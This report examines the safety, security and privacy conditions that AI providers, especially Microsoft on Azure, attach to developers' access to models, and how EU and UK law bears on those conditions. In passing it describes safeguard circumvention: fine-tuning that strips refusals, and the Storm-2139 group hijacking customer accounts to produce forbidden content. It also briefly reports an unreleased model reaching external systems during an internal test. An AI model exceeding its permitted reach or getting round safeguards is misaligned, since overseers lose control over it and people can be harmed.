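# Safety, security and privacy conditions on developers' access to AI models

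## How developers reach AI models and what conditions can be attached

Much of the software that uses artificial intelligence runs on a model that somebody else trained. The company that trains or hosts the model is the provider, and the outside person or organisation that builds software on it is the developer. An access condition is a requirement the developer must meet to get, keep or expand access to a model. Examples include accepting a usage policy, proving one's identity with a passport, agreeing that the provider's staff may read suspicious prompts, and being based in a permitted country. How much a condition can achieve depends first on how the developer accesses the model, because this determines what the provider can still see, change or stop after granting access.

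### Four routes to a model

The most direct route is the provider's own API, an interface through which a developer's software sends requests to a model running on the provider's computers. Because every prompt passes through the provider's servers, the provider can filter, log or refuse it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, by default keeps "abuse monitoring logs" for up to 30 days. These may contain prompts, answers and the results of its classifiers, programs that flag suspect requests or answers. Customers need OpenAI's prior approval for zero data retention, under which the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them. The provider can also withdraw a model. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or compliance concerns require it to act sooner.

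A cloud company can resell the same model from its own data centres, in which case the provider sees much less of how customers use it. On Amazon Bedrock, the model service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), the provider delivers its software and AWS copies it into accounts that the provider cannot enter. AWS says the provider has no access to the logs or to customers' prompts and completions. The reseller polices use instead. According to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS may run automated checks, email a customer to ask what it is doing, and suspend a customer that breaks the terms or fails to reply. Providers keep some influence through their contracts with the reseller. AWS's *Data retention* lists three Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, that customers can use only if they allow AWS to keep and review their traffic, because Anthropic requires human review. AWS does not pass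 the content on to Anthropic.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on the developer's own examples, to improve it at a particular task or make it answer in a particular style. When a provider offers this as a service, the developer uploads a dataset, the provider runs the training, and the new model stays on the provider's machines. The provider can therefore inspect both the data and the model. On its cloud service Azure, Microsoft screens the training data for harmful content, stops the job if it finds too much, and tests the finished model before the developer can deploy it. Both checks are useful because fine-tuning can undo safeguards, the technical measures that block, reroute or flag requests. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a dataset that looks benign can do this. OpenAI told developers that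 it closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers on May 7, 2026, and will stop taking new jobs from existing customers on January 6, 2027. Models those customers have already tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model they were built on.

An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can download and run without the provider's computers. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that the provider can no longer observe how people use the model or trace abuse to a source, and that a corrected version helps only those who choose to install it. Users can also remove the safeguards and share the altered copy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise describes the spread of these models as irreversible and their safeguards as relatively easy to remove.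 Because the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and retrain, Tse and colleagues place the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models mainly with well-resourced actors. The provider can still attach a licence to the weights, but it can't enforce the licence by cutting off access.

### Structured access and the dual-use problem

The idea of renting out a model instead of publishing it to improve safety predates current AI products. In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Brundage, Avin and colleagues looked for lessons in the history of dual-use technologies, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, such as chemicals, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology. Shevlane argued in *Structured Access* (2022) that AI is dual-use on two levels. People can use a system directly for good or ill, and they can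 modify a system designed only for good so that it does harm.

Each level needs its own kind of control. Use controls govern who may use a system and for what. Some are built into the software, such as trained refusals, and others are procedural, such as vetting applicants. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying the system to get around the use controls. Without them, use controls offer little protection, because anyone with the files can retrain the model to remove its refusals. Shevlane therefore preferred cloud access, where users can work with the model as a tool but never receive its files.

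Shevlane argues that partial publication does not solve the problem, because users who know too little cannot run the model and those who know enough can do anything with it. Shevlane's example is DialoGPT, a Microsoft chatbot. Its makers feared offensive output, so they released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users either could not generate text or found a substitute for the missing code online. By contrast, approved users could reach GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, only through an API or a web page. OpenAI sorted proposed uses into those it considered generally safe, those it banned and those it would judge case by case. By 2024, catalogues of safety measures commonly included this kind of controlled access. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes it as access through one central point, where the provider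 can monitor use and cut off users who misuse the model.

Structured access leaves open how the provider should tell a good use from a bad one. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, observes that the same query can be harmless or harmful depending on who sends it and why, and that a safety system usually has neither piece of information. A request for code that breaks through a login page may come from a tester hired by the site's owner or from a thief. A model given only the text will refuse some testers and help some thieves. Wybitul proposes giving dual-use answers only to verified users, and providers have since built vetted-access programmes on that principle. The tiers can differ widely in what they allow. In OpenAI's own tests, a specialised security model responded to 95% of advanced security requests and the general model to 1.5%, according to Axios'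 *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

### The case for broad access and the case for restriction

Tse and colleagues, who also examine the risks, list many reasons for openness. Outside researchers can check a company's claims against the model's behaviour. Small firms can build on a frontier model without paying to train one, which lowers barriers to entry and puts competitive pressure on the few companies that can train their own. Organisations with sensitive data can keep it on their own premises, and security teams can adapt a model and run it on their own infrastructure. Most of these arguments for open weights also apply, less strongly, to API access, and each condition the provider adds weakens them further.

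In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue that restricted access can weaken outside scrutiny of AI models. Evaluators who can test only the product on sale cannot see what the model could do without its safeguards, and rate limits may leave them with too few samples for a statistically significant result. Even evaluators with early access may have little time, as when Apollo, an outside evaluator, and the British government's AI institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues concede that deeper access is also risky, because an evaluator who may fine-tune a model and inspect its classifiers learns how to defeat them. They think that confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts and similar tools from other industries can probably contain this risk.

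The case for restricting access is that the possible harm is large and mistakes are hard to reverse. Shah and colleagues, writing for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, consider only harms severe enough to hurt humanity as a whole, and argue that developers of systems that could cause them have to prepare before the evidence is clear. A provider that discovers a dangerous ability in a hosted model can switch it off, but it cannot take back a model it has published.

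Shevlane anticipated the objection that structured access concentrates power in companies with a commercial interest in selling the service. One reply was that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, much as the law forbids shops to sell alcohol to minors. Another was that open release is less democratic than it looks, because it gives each user the freedom to use the technology but no say over how others use it. The second point is fair, but a developer whom a provider turns away can't use the model and has no say over how others use it either. The first reply is stronger, but it depends on somebody writing the rules. Until then, the company that sells the model also judges the applicants, some of whom may be its competitors.

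### Before, during and after use

Shah and colleagues describe how a restrictive provider would vet developers who apply for access. The aim is to make it "difficult or unappealing" for bad actors to reach a model's dangerous capabilities. The provider first weighs threats against benefits to decide which uses justify access to a dual-use capability. The applicant then submits a statement of intended use, as university scientists do for dual-use experiments. Next, the provider checks the applicant's identity, following the "know your customer" checks that banks perform. It may ask for government-issued ID, consult lists of known terrorists, search the news and look through the applicant's past queries. Internet addresses in sanctioned or high-risk countries are another warning sign, but the provider may have to prohibit VPNs, which disguise a user's location, for this sign to be useful.

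A provider can give approved applicants a dangerous capability in two ways. It can run two models, one with the capability and one without, and give vetted users separate access to the first. Or it can offer everyone the full model and check permissions only when a request involves the dual-use capability, which lets more people use the better model. Shah and colleagues call the field nascent and take most of their examples from banking and gene synthesis. They describe how access review could be designed but give no evidence that it stops misuse of AI. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a proposal for favouring cyber defenders, suggests that an independent body, rather than the provider, could accredit qualified experts and manage their access.

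Once the developer is connected, conditions apply to the traffic. A rate limit caps the number of requests, which slows abuse and also hinders distillation, training one model on another's answers. Classifiers check the traffic for dangerous content. If one flags something, the provider can end the exchange, add an instruction that steers the model towards refusing, or send the request to a weaker model. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that detectors may flag too many harmless requests, slow the service down and cost a lot to run.

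According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests to the model GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels gets an error and a warning email. If it continues past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI ends its access to the model. A developer can attach a stable identifier to each of its users so that OpenAI can block one of them without cutting off the rest, but OpenAI says it cannot currently unblock an individual identifier. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a more lenient procedure for hacking-related requests, with temporary suspensions and an appeal through customer support, and acknowledges that the system will occasionally flag legitimate defensive work. A provider can also sue a customer for breaking its terms, but only if it knows who the customer is and a court can reach them, so this option depends on the initial identity check.

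### Three duties: safety, security and privacy

Providers justify these measures on grounds of safety, security and privacy. Safety means preventing harmful use, as when OpenAI blocks end users who show suspicious biological or chemical activity. Security means protecting accounts and models from theft. The Next Web reported that Daybreak, OpenAI's vetted-access programme for cyber defenders, required every individual account holder to adopt a hardware security key from September 1, 2026. The key makes it harder for a thief to take over an account that has already passed the vetting, though it is no evidence of the holder's own intentions. Privacy means protecting the people whose data passes through the service. In one small example, OpenAI asks developers to scramble ("hash") their users' email addresses before using them as identifiers, so that it can block a person without learning the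 address.

A measure that serves one duty may work against another. Prompt logs help a provider find abuse, but they also contain whatever patients, clients or employees typed. OpenAI's customers with zero data retention gain confidentiality, but they face more interruptions when they use its models with advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI adds a layer of blocking on their individual requests, presumably because it has less to review later.

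### Capability thresholds

Providers apply stricter conditions to models that reach a capability threshold, which is a tested level of ability. Shah and colleagues set this threshold at the point where access to a model would make someone significantly more able to cause severe harm than existing tools do. Nobody can ethically let an amateur try to build a biological weapon, so evaluators may test the model indirectly, for example with an examination on making a pathogen. Because companies cannot test continuously, they also leave a margin and act before the model reaches the threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes the ideal as an if-then rule: if a measured risk reaches a set level, the company must have matching protection in place or pause.

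The terms depend on the model as well as the customer. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI rates models for certain dangerous abilities, and the relevant ratings here are High and, above it, Critical. It rates GPT-5.6 Cyber as High and GPT-6 Cyber as Critical for cybersecurity, and runs extra automated checks on API models with either rating. A developer that switches to one of these models from an ordinary one therefore faces new conditions, even if its identity and purpose stay the same. To use GPT-6 Cyber, it must also list in advance the internet addresses from which it will send requests. Uncertainty about a model's abilities can be enough to tighten the terms. In 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a coming model, Astra. It then planned to offer the model's most advanced cybersecurity functions first to a group of testers and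 later to vetted defenders. For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues want warnings to be triggered even earlier, because the provider cannot tighten the terms after releasing the weights.

A threshold can be an objective criterion if the provider publishes the test and the score that counts, but few do so precisely. Stelling and colleagues graded the published safety frameworks of twelve companies against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. The criteria are demanding for a young field, and the grades measure written commitments, which may differ from practice. But the faults they found directly affect developers. Thresholds often depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable meaning, and phrases like "may consider" let the company decide when the moment comes. Providers can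 also change their rules. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI said in August 2026 it was rewriting its own, after an unreleased model had reached external systems during an internal test.

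## Microsoft's 2024 promise of broad access and its conditions on Azure

In February 2024 Microsoft published eleven AI Access Principles, promising to make its AI infrastructure, models and tools broadly available to software developers around the world. The same day, it announced a partnership with Mistral, a French AI company whose models it would host. At the time Microsoft also sold OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and developed the supercomputers on which OpenAI trained them. Many developers therefore depended on Microsoft even when another company had made the model they wanted.

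Regulators were already asking whether AI would lead to new monopolies, according to Computer Weekly's *Microsoft goes public with pledges to foster innovation and drive competition*. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the new principles with the Windows Principles of 2006, which the company adopted after more than 15 years of disputes and lawsuits over its position in the PC operating system market. Smith recalled that a member of the Federal Trade Commission, a US competition regulator, said in 2006 that Microsoft would probably have avoided many problems by adopting them ten years earlier. Microsoft was making its AI promises early. It called them self-regulation and said it expected competition law to keep changing.

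### What Microsoft promised and on what terms

The first two principles deal most directly with access. Under the first, Microsoft expands its data centres so that more companies can train and run proprietary or open-source models there. Under the second, it offers models and development tools to application developers everywhere and lets them fine-tune models on their own data. Smith said start-ups were among the developers who could build on OpenAI's most powerful models through the Azure OpenAI Service.

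Five more principles concern choice and fair treatment. Microsoft provides public APIs that let developers use the models it hosts from software running on any cloud. The APIs are public in the sense that Microsoft publishes their documentation, but a developer still needs an account and, for some models, approval. Microsoft also supports a common interface to telephone networks, lets developers sell their AI products with or without its marketplace, and helps customers move their data to another cloud.

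Microsoft's remaining promise in this group is not to use non-public information about developers' models on Azure to compete with those models. This matters to a company that trains its own model on Microsoft's machines. It may be less useful to a start-up that builds an application on OpenAI's model and has to tell Microsoft what the application is for, because the promise covers models and does not mention applications. The last four principles cover security, responsible AI, training in AI skills and the environment.

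Microsoft attached a condition to all eleven principles. Because of "safety, security, privacy, and other issues", it wrote, it must apply them "subject to objective and effective standards" to comply with the law and protect the public. It promised to discuss these standards later in the announcement, but the closest it came was to describe its Responsible AI Standard, an internal guide that covers fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. Microsoft added that the guide keeps changing. It named several concerns, including child protection and faked election material, but gave no test that an applicant could pass or fail. It also did not explain who would judge an application or how a rejected developer could appeal.

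Microsoft defined neither "objective" nor "effective". "Objective" could mean that two people applying a rule to the same applicant would reach the same answer. It could also mean that the rule is based on the danger it is supposed to reduce, not on the commercial interest of the company applying it, and competition law has its own tests for that. A rule can easily be objective in the first sense but not the second. Showing that a condition is effective requires evidence that it prevents harm, and Microsoft did not commit to publishing any.

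### Face recognition, the first restricted service

By 2024 Microsoft already required customers to get approval before using some AI services on Azure, under a policy called Limited Access. Microsoft introduced the policy in June 2022 in *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. New customers had to apply to use face recognition and describe their use case. Existing customers had until June 30, 2023 to get approval or lose access.

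Microsoft's conditions varied by function. Any customer could still use face detection, which finds a face in a picture and reports, for example, whether it is blurred or wearing glasses. Customers needed approval to use face recognition, which identifies whose face it is. Microsoft withdrew functions that claimed to infer a person's emotions, gender or age from a photograph. It explained that experts do not agree on a definition of "emotions", that the link between expression and feeling varies across regions and groups, and that customers could use such inferences to discriminate against people or unfairly deny them services.

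These reasons are specific to each function, so a developer could at least see what the company had restricted and why. However, Microsoft made one exception, which benefited its own products. It kept the withdrawn functions for accessibility in applications such as Seeing AI, its app for people with impaired sight. An outside developer of a competing app could no longer get them through the Face API.

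Eligibility was narrower than the announcement suggested. InnovationAus' *Microsoft retires facial analysis capability under responsible AI* reported that only customers working directly with a Microsoft accounts team could apply. Approval also depended on the proposed use, such as spotting duplicate accounts or personalising a shared device. In 2025, Microsoft still had the same requirement for face recognition and reserved "sole discretion" over who got access.

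One of Microsoft's face-recognition rules leaves almost no discretion. On June 11, 2020, the company announced that it would not sell the technology to US police departments until the country had strong regulation grounded in human rights. Microsoft's Azure contract forbids customers to use face recognition if they are US police departments or let one use the service, and the company may suspend violators immediately. *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*, in Biometric Update, reported that in May 2024 Microsoft extended the ban to the Azure OpenAI Service. Anyone can tell whether an organisation is a US police department, so the criterion is objective in the first sense. It is harder to tell whether a software company has a police department as a client, and for that Microsoft relies at least partly on a declaration developers make when they set up the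 service.

### From registering every use to designating models

Microsoft sold OpenAI's models under the same policy. In July 2024, five months after the company had promised broad availability, Microsoft's *Limited access to Azure OpenAI Service* still restricted the service to "approved enterprise customers and partners". Applicants filled in a form and selected every intended use from a list that depended on the models requested. Approval covered only those uses, so a developer that had registered a customer-service chatbot and later wanted to summarise contracts might have had to file a second form. Microsoft granted access at its "sole discretion based on eligibility criteria and a vetting process", so even a start-up that met the criteria was not assured of approval.

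By November 2024, under its *Limited access for Azure OpenAI Service*, Microsoft had made all Azure customers eligible unless the service indicated otherwise. They could use the models for any purpose that complied with their contract and a code of conduct, and they no longer had to declare their uses in advance. For most developers, this brought Azure much closer to the broad access Microsoft had promised in February.

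The 2026 rule keeps this default and applies it to all the models that Microsoft itself sells in Foundry, the part of Azure where developers choose and run models. Microsoft now asks developers for a registration form only if they want to use a model it has designated as Limited Access, or to modify the guardrails (Microsoft's current name for its content filters) or the abuse monitoring.

This rule no longer includes the phrase "sole discretion", and access to designated models now depends on "eligibility criteria determined by Microsoft". Access has changed a lot since mid-2024 for developers who want an ordinary model, because a published rule now grants what used to depend on an individual decision. Little has changed for those who want a designated model, since the 2024 wording already mentioned eligibility criteria and Microsoft still writes, applies and can change them. The new wording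 suggests that criteria exist before an application arrives, whereas "sole discretion" allowed the company to refuse somebody who met them. But Microsoft's general access rule doesn't give the criteria for designated models, and an applicant who doesn't know them can't show that the company misapplied them.

The designations themselves are public. Microsoft's release notes, spring 2026 model list and launch announcements give the following conditions for some of OpenAI's models.

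| Date | Model | Condition on Azure at release |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1, a reasoning model | Registration |
| March 2025 | computer-use-preview, which operates a mouse and keyboard | Separate registration, even for customers approved for other restricted models |
| April 2025 | GPT-image-1, an image generator | Registration |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Registration |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 mini, nano and chat | No registration |
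| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Enough quota, which some customers had to request |
| 2026 | GPT-5.6 series | Generally available |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Limited Access Program |

Some of these choices look like judgements about risk. A model that controls a computer can do damage that a chatbot cannot, and Microsoft made even approved customers apply again for it. The reasons for other choices are less clear. Microsoft (2025) told developers that customers who already had access to o3, an earlier reasoning model, could use GPT-5 without a new application. By spring 2026, Microsoft's list no longer included a registration notice for o1 or GPT-5, though there was still one for computer-use-preview. A restriction lifted within months may reflect caution about a new model, a shortage of computing capacity at launch, or both.

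Microsoft openly limited access to GPT-5.5 because of capacity. It sorts subscriptions into quota tiers, which determine how much of a model each can use. The top two tiers, 5 and 6, received GPT-5.5 quota automatically, while some of the others had to request it. A small developer without quota cannot deploy the model, just as if it had failed a safety review, even though this condition has nothing to do with misuse.

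Microsoft made the GPT-5.6 series generally available in 2026, then returned to restricted release for its successor, GPT-6 Astra. On September 3 it began offering Astra to "participating customers" without saying how it had chosen them. OpenAI's warning about Astra's cyber capabilities was an obvious reason for care, but Microsoft gave no reason for the restriction in its launch announcement.

*Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), by the software-licensing consultancy SAMexpert, reports that Microsoft changed its contract in June 2026 to extend the Limited Access framework to every Azure service that incorporates AI. Microsoft also applied its code of conduct to every model deployed through Foundry, including other companies' models. It added Microsoft Discovery to the restricted list without describing the service or explaining why it was restricted. It also moved the terms set by model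 makers such as Meta and Mistral from the contract to a documentation page. Changes to the contract appear in a monthly log with an effective date, but Microsoft can edit the documentation at any time, so SAMexpert advises customers to monitor the page.

### Who can turn off the safeguards

For most developers, the remaining approval process covers guardrails and abuse monitoring. Guardrails act on each request and block content that a classifier rates as harmful. Every customer can adjust the severity at which a guardrail blocks content, but customers need approval to turn one partly or fully off.

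Abuse monitoring looks for patterns across many requests. According to Microsoft, classifiers first rate the severity of any harmful text or images in prompts and answers. A second system then scores the customer's behaviour over time, giving more weight to repeated attempts to get round the safeguards. Another AI model normally reviews suspicious material. If that model's confidence is too low, an authorised Microsoft employee may read the material. For services located in the European Economic Area, the employee must also be located there. When Microsoft confirms abuse, it emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before the company suspends access.

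A developer can have good reasons for wanting less filtering and human review. Software for a counselling service or a criminal law firm will send the model accounts of violence and abuse that a filter may block. A company that handles medical records may have no right to let Microsoft's staff read them. Microsoft acknowledges the second problem and lets eligible customers apply for modified abuse monitoring, which removes the human review. It warns that detection may then be less accurate, so it has to decide which customers it trusts enough to exempt.

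Microsoft decides such applications largely by commercial relationship. In 2026 it accepts them only from customers and partners that one of its account teams manages or that belong to an eligible programme, and these must meet further requirements. The 2024 versions of the rule mentioned only account teams. Some advanced models may have stricter criteria for turning off monitoring. In its 2025 Limited Access FAQ, Microsoft said it could not accept requests to become a managed customer. Unmanaged applicants could still send in the form and might hear about an eligibility programme. Microsoft rejected forms sent from personal email addresses and promised a reply within five to ten business days, or longer in some cases.

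Managed status is objective in the first sense, since a customer either has an account team or does not. It can also be defended as a safety measure, because an account team knows who the customer is, has some idea what it is building and can phone somebody when the traffic looks odd. Checking thousands of small applicants as thoroughly would be expensive. Yet the status shows little about whether a particular use is legitimate or whether the customer protects its systems well. A large firm can meet the requirement despite careless security, while a careful two-person company cannot qualify even by passing an audit or supplying documents. A small developer must therefore design its product around the default safeguards, hope for a place in a programme, or buy from another provider.

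A start-up ran into this difficulty in spring 2026, according to Bell (2026) in *Azure OpenAI API*, a thread on Microsoft's support forum. Its product has to process sensitive data, and it had already set its filters to block only high-risk content. The service still blocked one of its prompts, wrongly in Bell's view, even after the company had removed everything that might be misread. The start-up applied for modified guardrails, but Microsoft turned it down, giving the reason as "Unmanaged" and adding that it could not accept applications for managed status. By then the start-up had been building its product for a year. One applicant's account can't establish how often Microsoft refuses such requests or whether the filter had made a mistake. But the stated reason matches the published rule, and it concerned the applicant's relationship with Microsoft, not the proposed use.

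### Stolen accounts and the Storm-2139 lawsuit

Vetting a customer protects a service only if that customer is the one using the account. In December 2024 Microsoft sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia over the misuse of customers' accounts. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI*, members of a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' credentials exposed in public sources and used them to get into accounts with AI services. They then altered what the services could do and resold the access with instructions for producing forbidden content. Some members wrote the tools for this, others adapted and sold them, often at several price levels, and buyers used them to make abusive images, many of celebrities. The tools were designed to exploit AI services including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service.

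Checks on the customers could not have prevented this, because the customers were genuine. A registration form can confirm that a company exists, has a sensible purpose and uses a business email address, but anyone who steals the company's credentials also gets its approved access. Strict vetting may even raise the price of stolen credentials, since they become the easiest way in for people who would fail the checks.

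Other conditions address stolen credentials more directly. Hardware keys, which OpenAI later required for Daybreak, protect a person's login but would not by themselves protect an API key that a developer had left in published code. Abuse monitoring can detect a change in an account's traffic, whoever is using the account. The exceptions for managed customers are therefore riskier than they look, even when the customer is trustworthy. If a thief stole credentials from a customer with modified abuse monitoring, no Microsoft employee would review the suspicious requests.

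The court hearing the lawsuit allowed Microsoft to seize a website central to the operation. The initial filing also helped the company learn more about the people involved, so a provider can sometimes start a case before it knows whom it is suing. In February 2025 Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had identified two more people in the United States but withheld their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations. After the court unsealed the filings, suspected members wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame one another, and some members published the lawyers' personal details.

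Microsoft cites this reaction as evidence that the case disrupted the group and deterred its members. The reaction does suggest that the suit worried them, but Microsoft gave no figures for misuse before and after the seizure, and it conceded that no disruption is complete in one day. An American civil judgment may also be hard to enforce against a defendant in Iran.

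## European and British rules on preventing misuse and excluding developers

Microsoft did not define its "objective and effective standards", and European and British law has no ready definition of such standards for AI models either. The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to reduce the risk of serious misuse, and restricting who can use a model is one accepted way to do that. Competition law, however, limits the reasons for which a powerful company may exclude others. A provider that turns a developer away on safety grounds may have to comply with both.

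### What the AI Act requires of model providers

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and be built into many products. Article 53 requires nearly all providers of these models to keep technical documentation for regulators, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers must also give companies that intend to integrate the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their duties under the Act. The European Commission's *Article 53*, consolidated to July 27, 2026, contains no changes from the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act.

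The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XII* reproduces the minimum contents of this information, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, input size and format, and licence. Because the duty also covers companies that intend to use the model but don't yet, a developer can apparently ask for the usage policy before it becomes a customer. But Article 53 gives the developer a right only to information, so a provider can hand over complete documentation and then refuse to sell it access. The minimum contents also don't include the provider's criteria for approving applicants. Providers that publish a model's weights under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the documentation duties, unless the model poses systemic risk.

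Article 55 of the Act covers models that pose systemic risk, which is roughly the risk of large-scale harm from the abilities of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft.

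These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, while providers of models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, as the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains, and include demanding information, getting access to a model and ordering its recall. The Commission can also fine providers of the newer models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

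Neither article mentions vetting developers, but the Code of Practice does. Providers can follow this voluntary document, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), which is part of the code, applies only to models with systemic risk. It lists staged access as one example of a possible safety measure, alongside filtering training data, monitoring prompts and answers, and training the model to refuse. A provider can stage access by limiting the API to vetted users, by admitting more users as it learns from monitoring, or by withholding the weights at first. The chapter doesn't specify who counts as vetted, what evidence an applicant should supply or how long a restricted stage may last.

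The Code is more specific about independent evaluators, the outside experts who test models for dangerous abilities. Signatories agree to give an adequate number of them free access, in some cases to the version with the fewest safeguards, and to publish suitable criteria for judging their applications. The drafters evidently thought that a provider could publish selection criteria without endangering safety, even when applicants would receive an unusually permissive model. The Code contains no matching commitment for developers who apply as vetted users.

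The Act encourages providers to be cautious. Signatories to the Code accept that they will often have to match the state of the art in reducing risk, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule the risk out. A provider that admits a dangerous user may breach Article 55, but it does not breach the Act by turning away harmless start-ups. Any limit on excessive refusal therefore has to come from outside the Act.

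### When a company may refuse access

A company may normally choose its customers, but Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union restricts that freedom for dominant companies, which may not abuse their position. In *Bronner* (1998), a small Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a larger rival to deliver its paper through the rival's home-delivery network. The EU's Court of Justice held that a refusal would be abusive only if it was likely to eliminate all competition from the publisher, access to the network was indispensable, with no actual or potential substitute, and the refusal had no objective justification. An objective justification is a legitimate reason, such as safety, that makes an otherwise abusive refusal lawful, and the dominant company has to prove it.

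The Court lowered this bar in 2025 for platforms that companies build for others to use. Enel X, an Italian company with an app for finding charging stations, had asked Google to make the app work with Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's screen. As Arnold & Porter (2025) recount, Google refused in September 2018 because it had developed templates only for media and messaging apps. When Enel X insisted, Google cited security and the cost of developing another template. Enel X complained to the Italian competition authority in February 2019, and Google published a suitable template in October 2020.

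According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025), such a refusal can be abusive even if the platform only makes the outside app more attractive. Conventus Law explains that the Court did not require access to be indispensable because Google had built Android Auto intending to let other companies use it, whereas Bronner's rival had built its delivery network for its own business. Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025) notes that a developer's continued success without access does not clear the dominant company.

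The Court held that Google could refuse to develop a template for that kind of app if it would compromise the platform's security or integrity, or if it was technically impossible to make. Otherwise, Google had to develop one within a reasonable time, and could charge an appropriate price.

If a dominant model provider refused a developer access to its API, the Android Auto test would probably fit better than Bronner's, because an API for outside developers is, almost by definition, built for others to use. The developer would still have to show that the provider dominates some market for models, which is hard while several companies sell comparable models and others give their weights away. A start-up that has spent a year building on one model may be unable to leave in practice, but that dependence does not make the provider dominant in a market.

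The Digital Markets Act (DMA) avoids that argument by listing duties for very large platforms that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers. Under Article 6(7), a gatekeeper must give outside companies access, free of charge, to the same features of its operating system or virtual assistant that its own services use. It may take measures to protect the integrity of the system, but they must be "strictly necessary and proportionate" and the gatekeeper must justify them. This standard is stricter than a general appeal to security, because a gatekeeper cannot ban access if a permission prompt would protect users well enough.

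Article 6(12) of the DMA also requires gatekeepers to apply fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory conditions of access to their app stores, search engines and social networks. They must publish these conditions along with a way of settling disputes. In March 2025 the Commission told Apple to give developers requesting access to iPhone features better documentation, timely updates and a more predictable timetable for review.

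Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) proposed principles for the AI model market in September 2023, five months before Microsoft published its own, and revised them in April 2024. The access principle calls for continuing, ready access to key inputs without undue restrictions. The CMA was thinking mainly of companies that train models and need data, computing power, expertise and capital, but for a small software company the key input is the model itself. The fair dealing principle rules out anti-competitive conduct, including self-preferencing (treating one's own product better than a rival's) and tying (making customers take one product to get another). The remaining principles cover diversity, choice, transparency and accountability.

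The principles are guidance, and a developer cannot sue a provider for ignoring them. The CMA has stronger powers under the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024, which lets it set conduct requirements for companies it designates as having strategic market status. These requirements can make a company trade on fair and reasonable terms, explain important changes with reasonable notice, and run an effective complaints process for users and potential users, including developers it has refused. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google for search, and Apple and Google for their mobile platforms, but none of those designations covers a model API.

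| Rule | Does it bind the provider of a model API? | Effect on access |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Yes, for general-purpose models | Developers get information but no right to use the model |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Yes, for models with systemic risk | The provider must reduce risk and may restrict access to do so |
| Code of Practice | Only if the provider signs it | Lists vetted users and staged access as options |
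| Article 102 and the similar British prohibition | Only if the provider is dominant | A refusal may need an objective justification |
| DMA, Article 6(7) | No, it covers designated operating systems and virtual assistants | Serves as a model for judging security measures |
| CMA principles | No | Serve as a model for fair access |

For most model APIs, the binding rules favour restricting access, and the rules against exclusion are mainly useful as templates. Complying with the first set does not exempt a provider from the second. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission notes that its guidelines for model providers apply only to the AI Act, not to other EU laws.

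### Meta's ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Competition authorities have recently examined a technical justification for excluding AI companies, though from a messaging app rather than a model. Meta lets businesses connect their systems to WhatsApp through an API, and several companies had used it to offer AI assistants inside the app. On October 15, 2025, Meta changed the terms to ban AI providers from the API if AI was the main function they offered, "as determined by Meta in its sole discretion", a phrase Microsoft had also used for Azure approvals. The ban applied immediately to new users, while existing users had until January 15, 2026. A restaurant, for example, could still use AI to take orders, and Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, stayed in WhatsApp.

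The ban excluded OpenAI's ChatGPT and two much smaller products. One was Luzia, an assistant from the Spanish company Elcano, which launched and built its first audience on messaging apps. When Elcano tried to move its WhatsApp users to its own app in 2024, Luzia's monthly users fell by 50–60%. The other was Poke, which a Californian start-up had designed to work only inside messaging apps.

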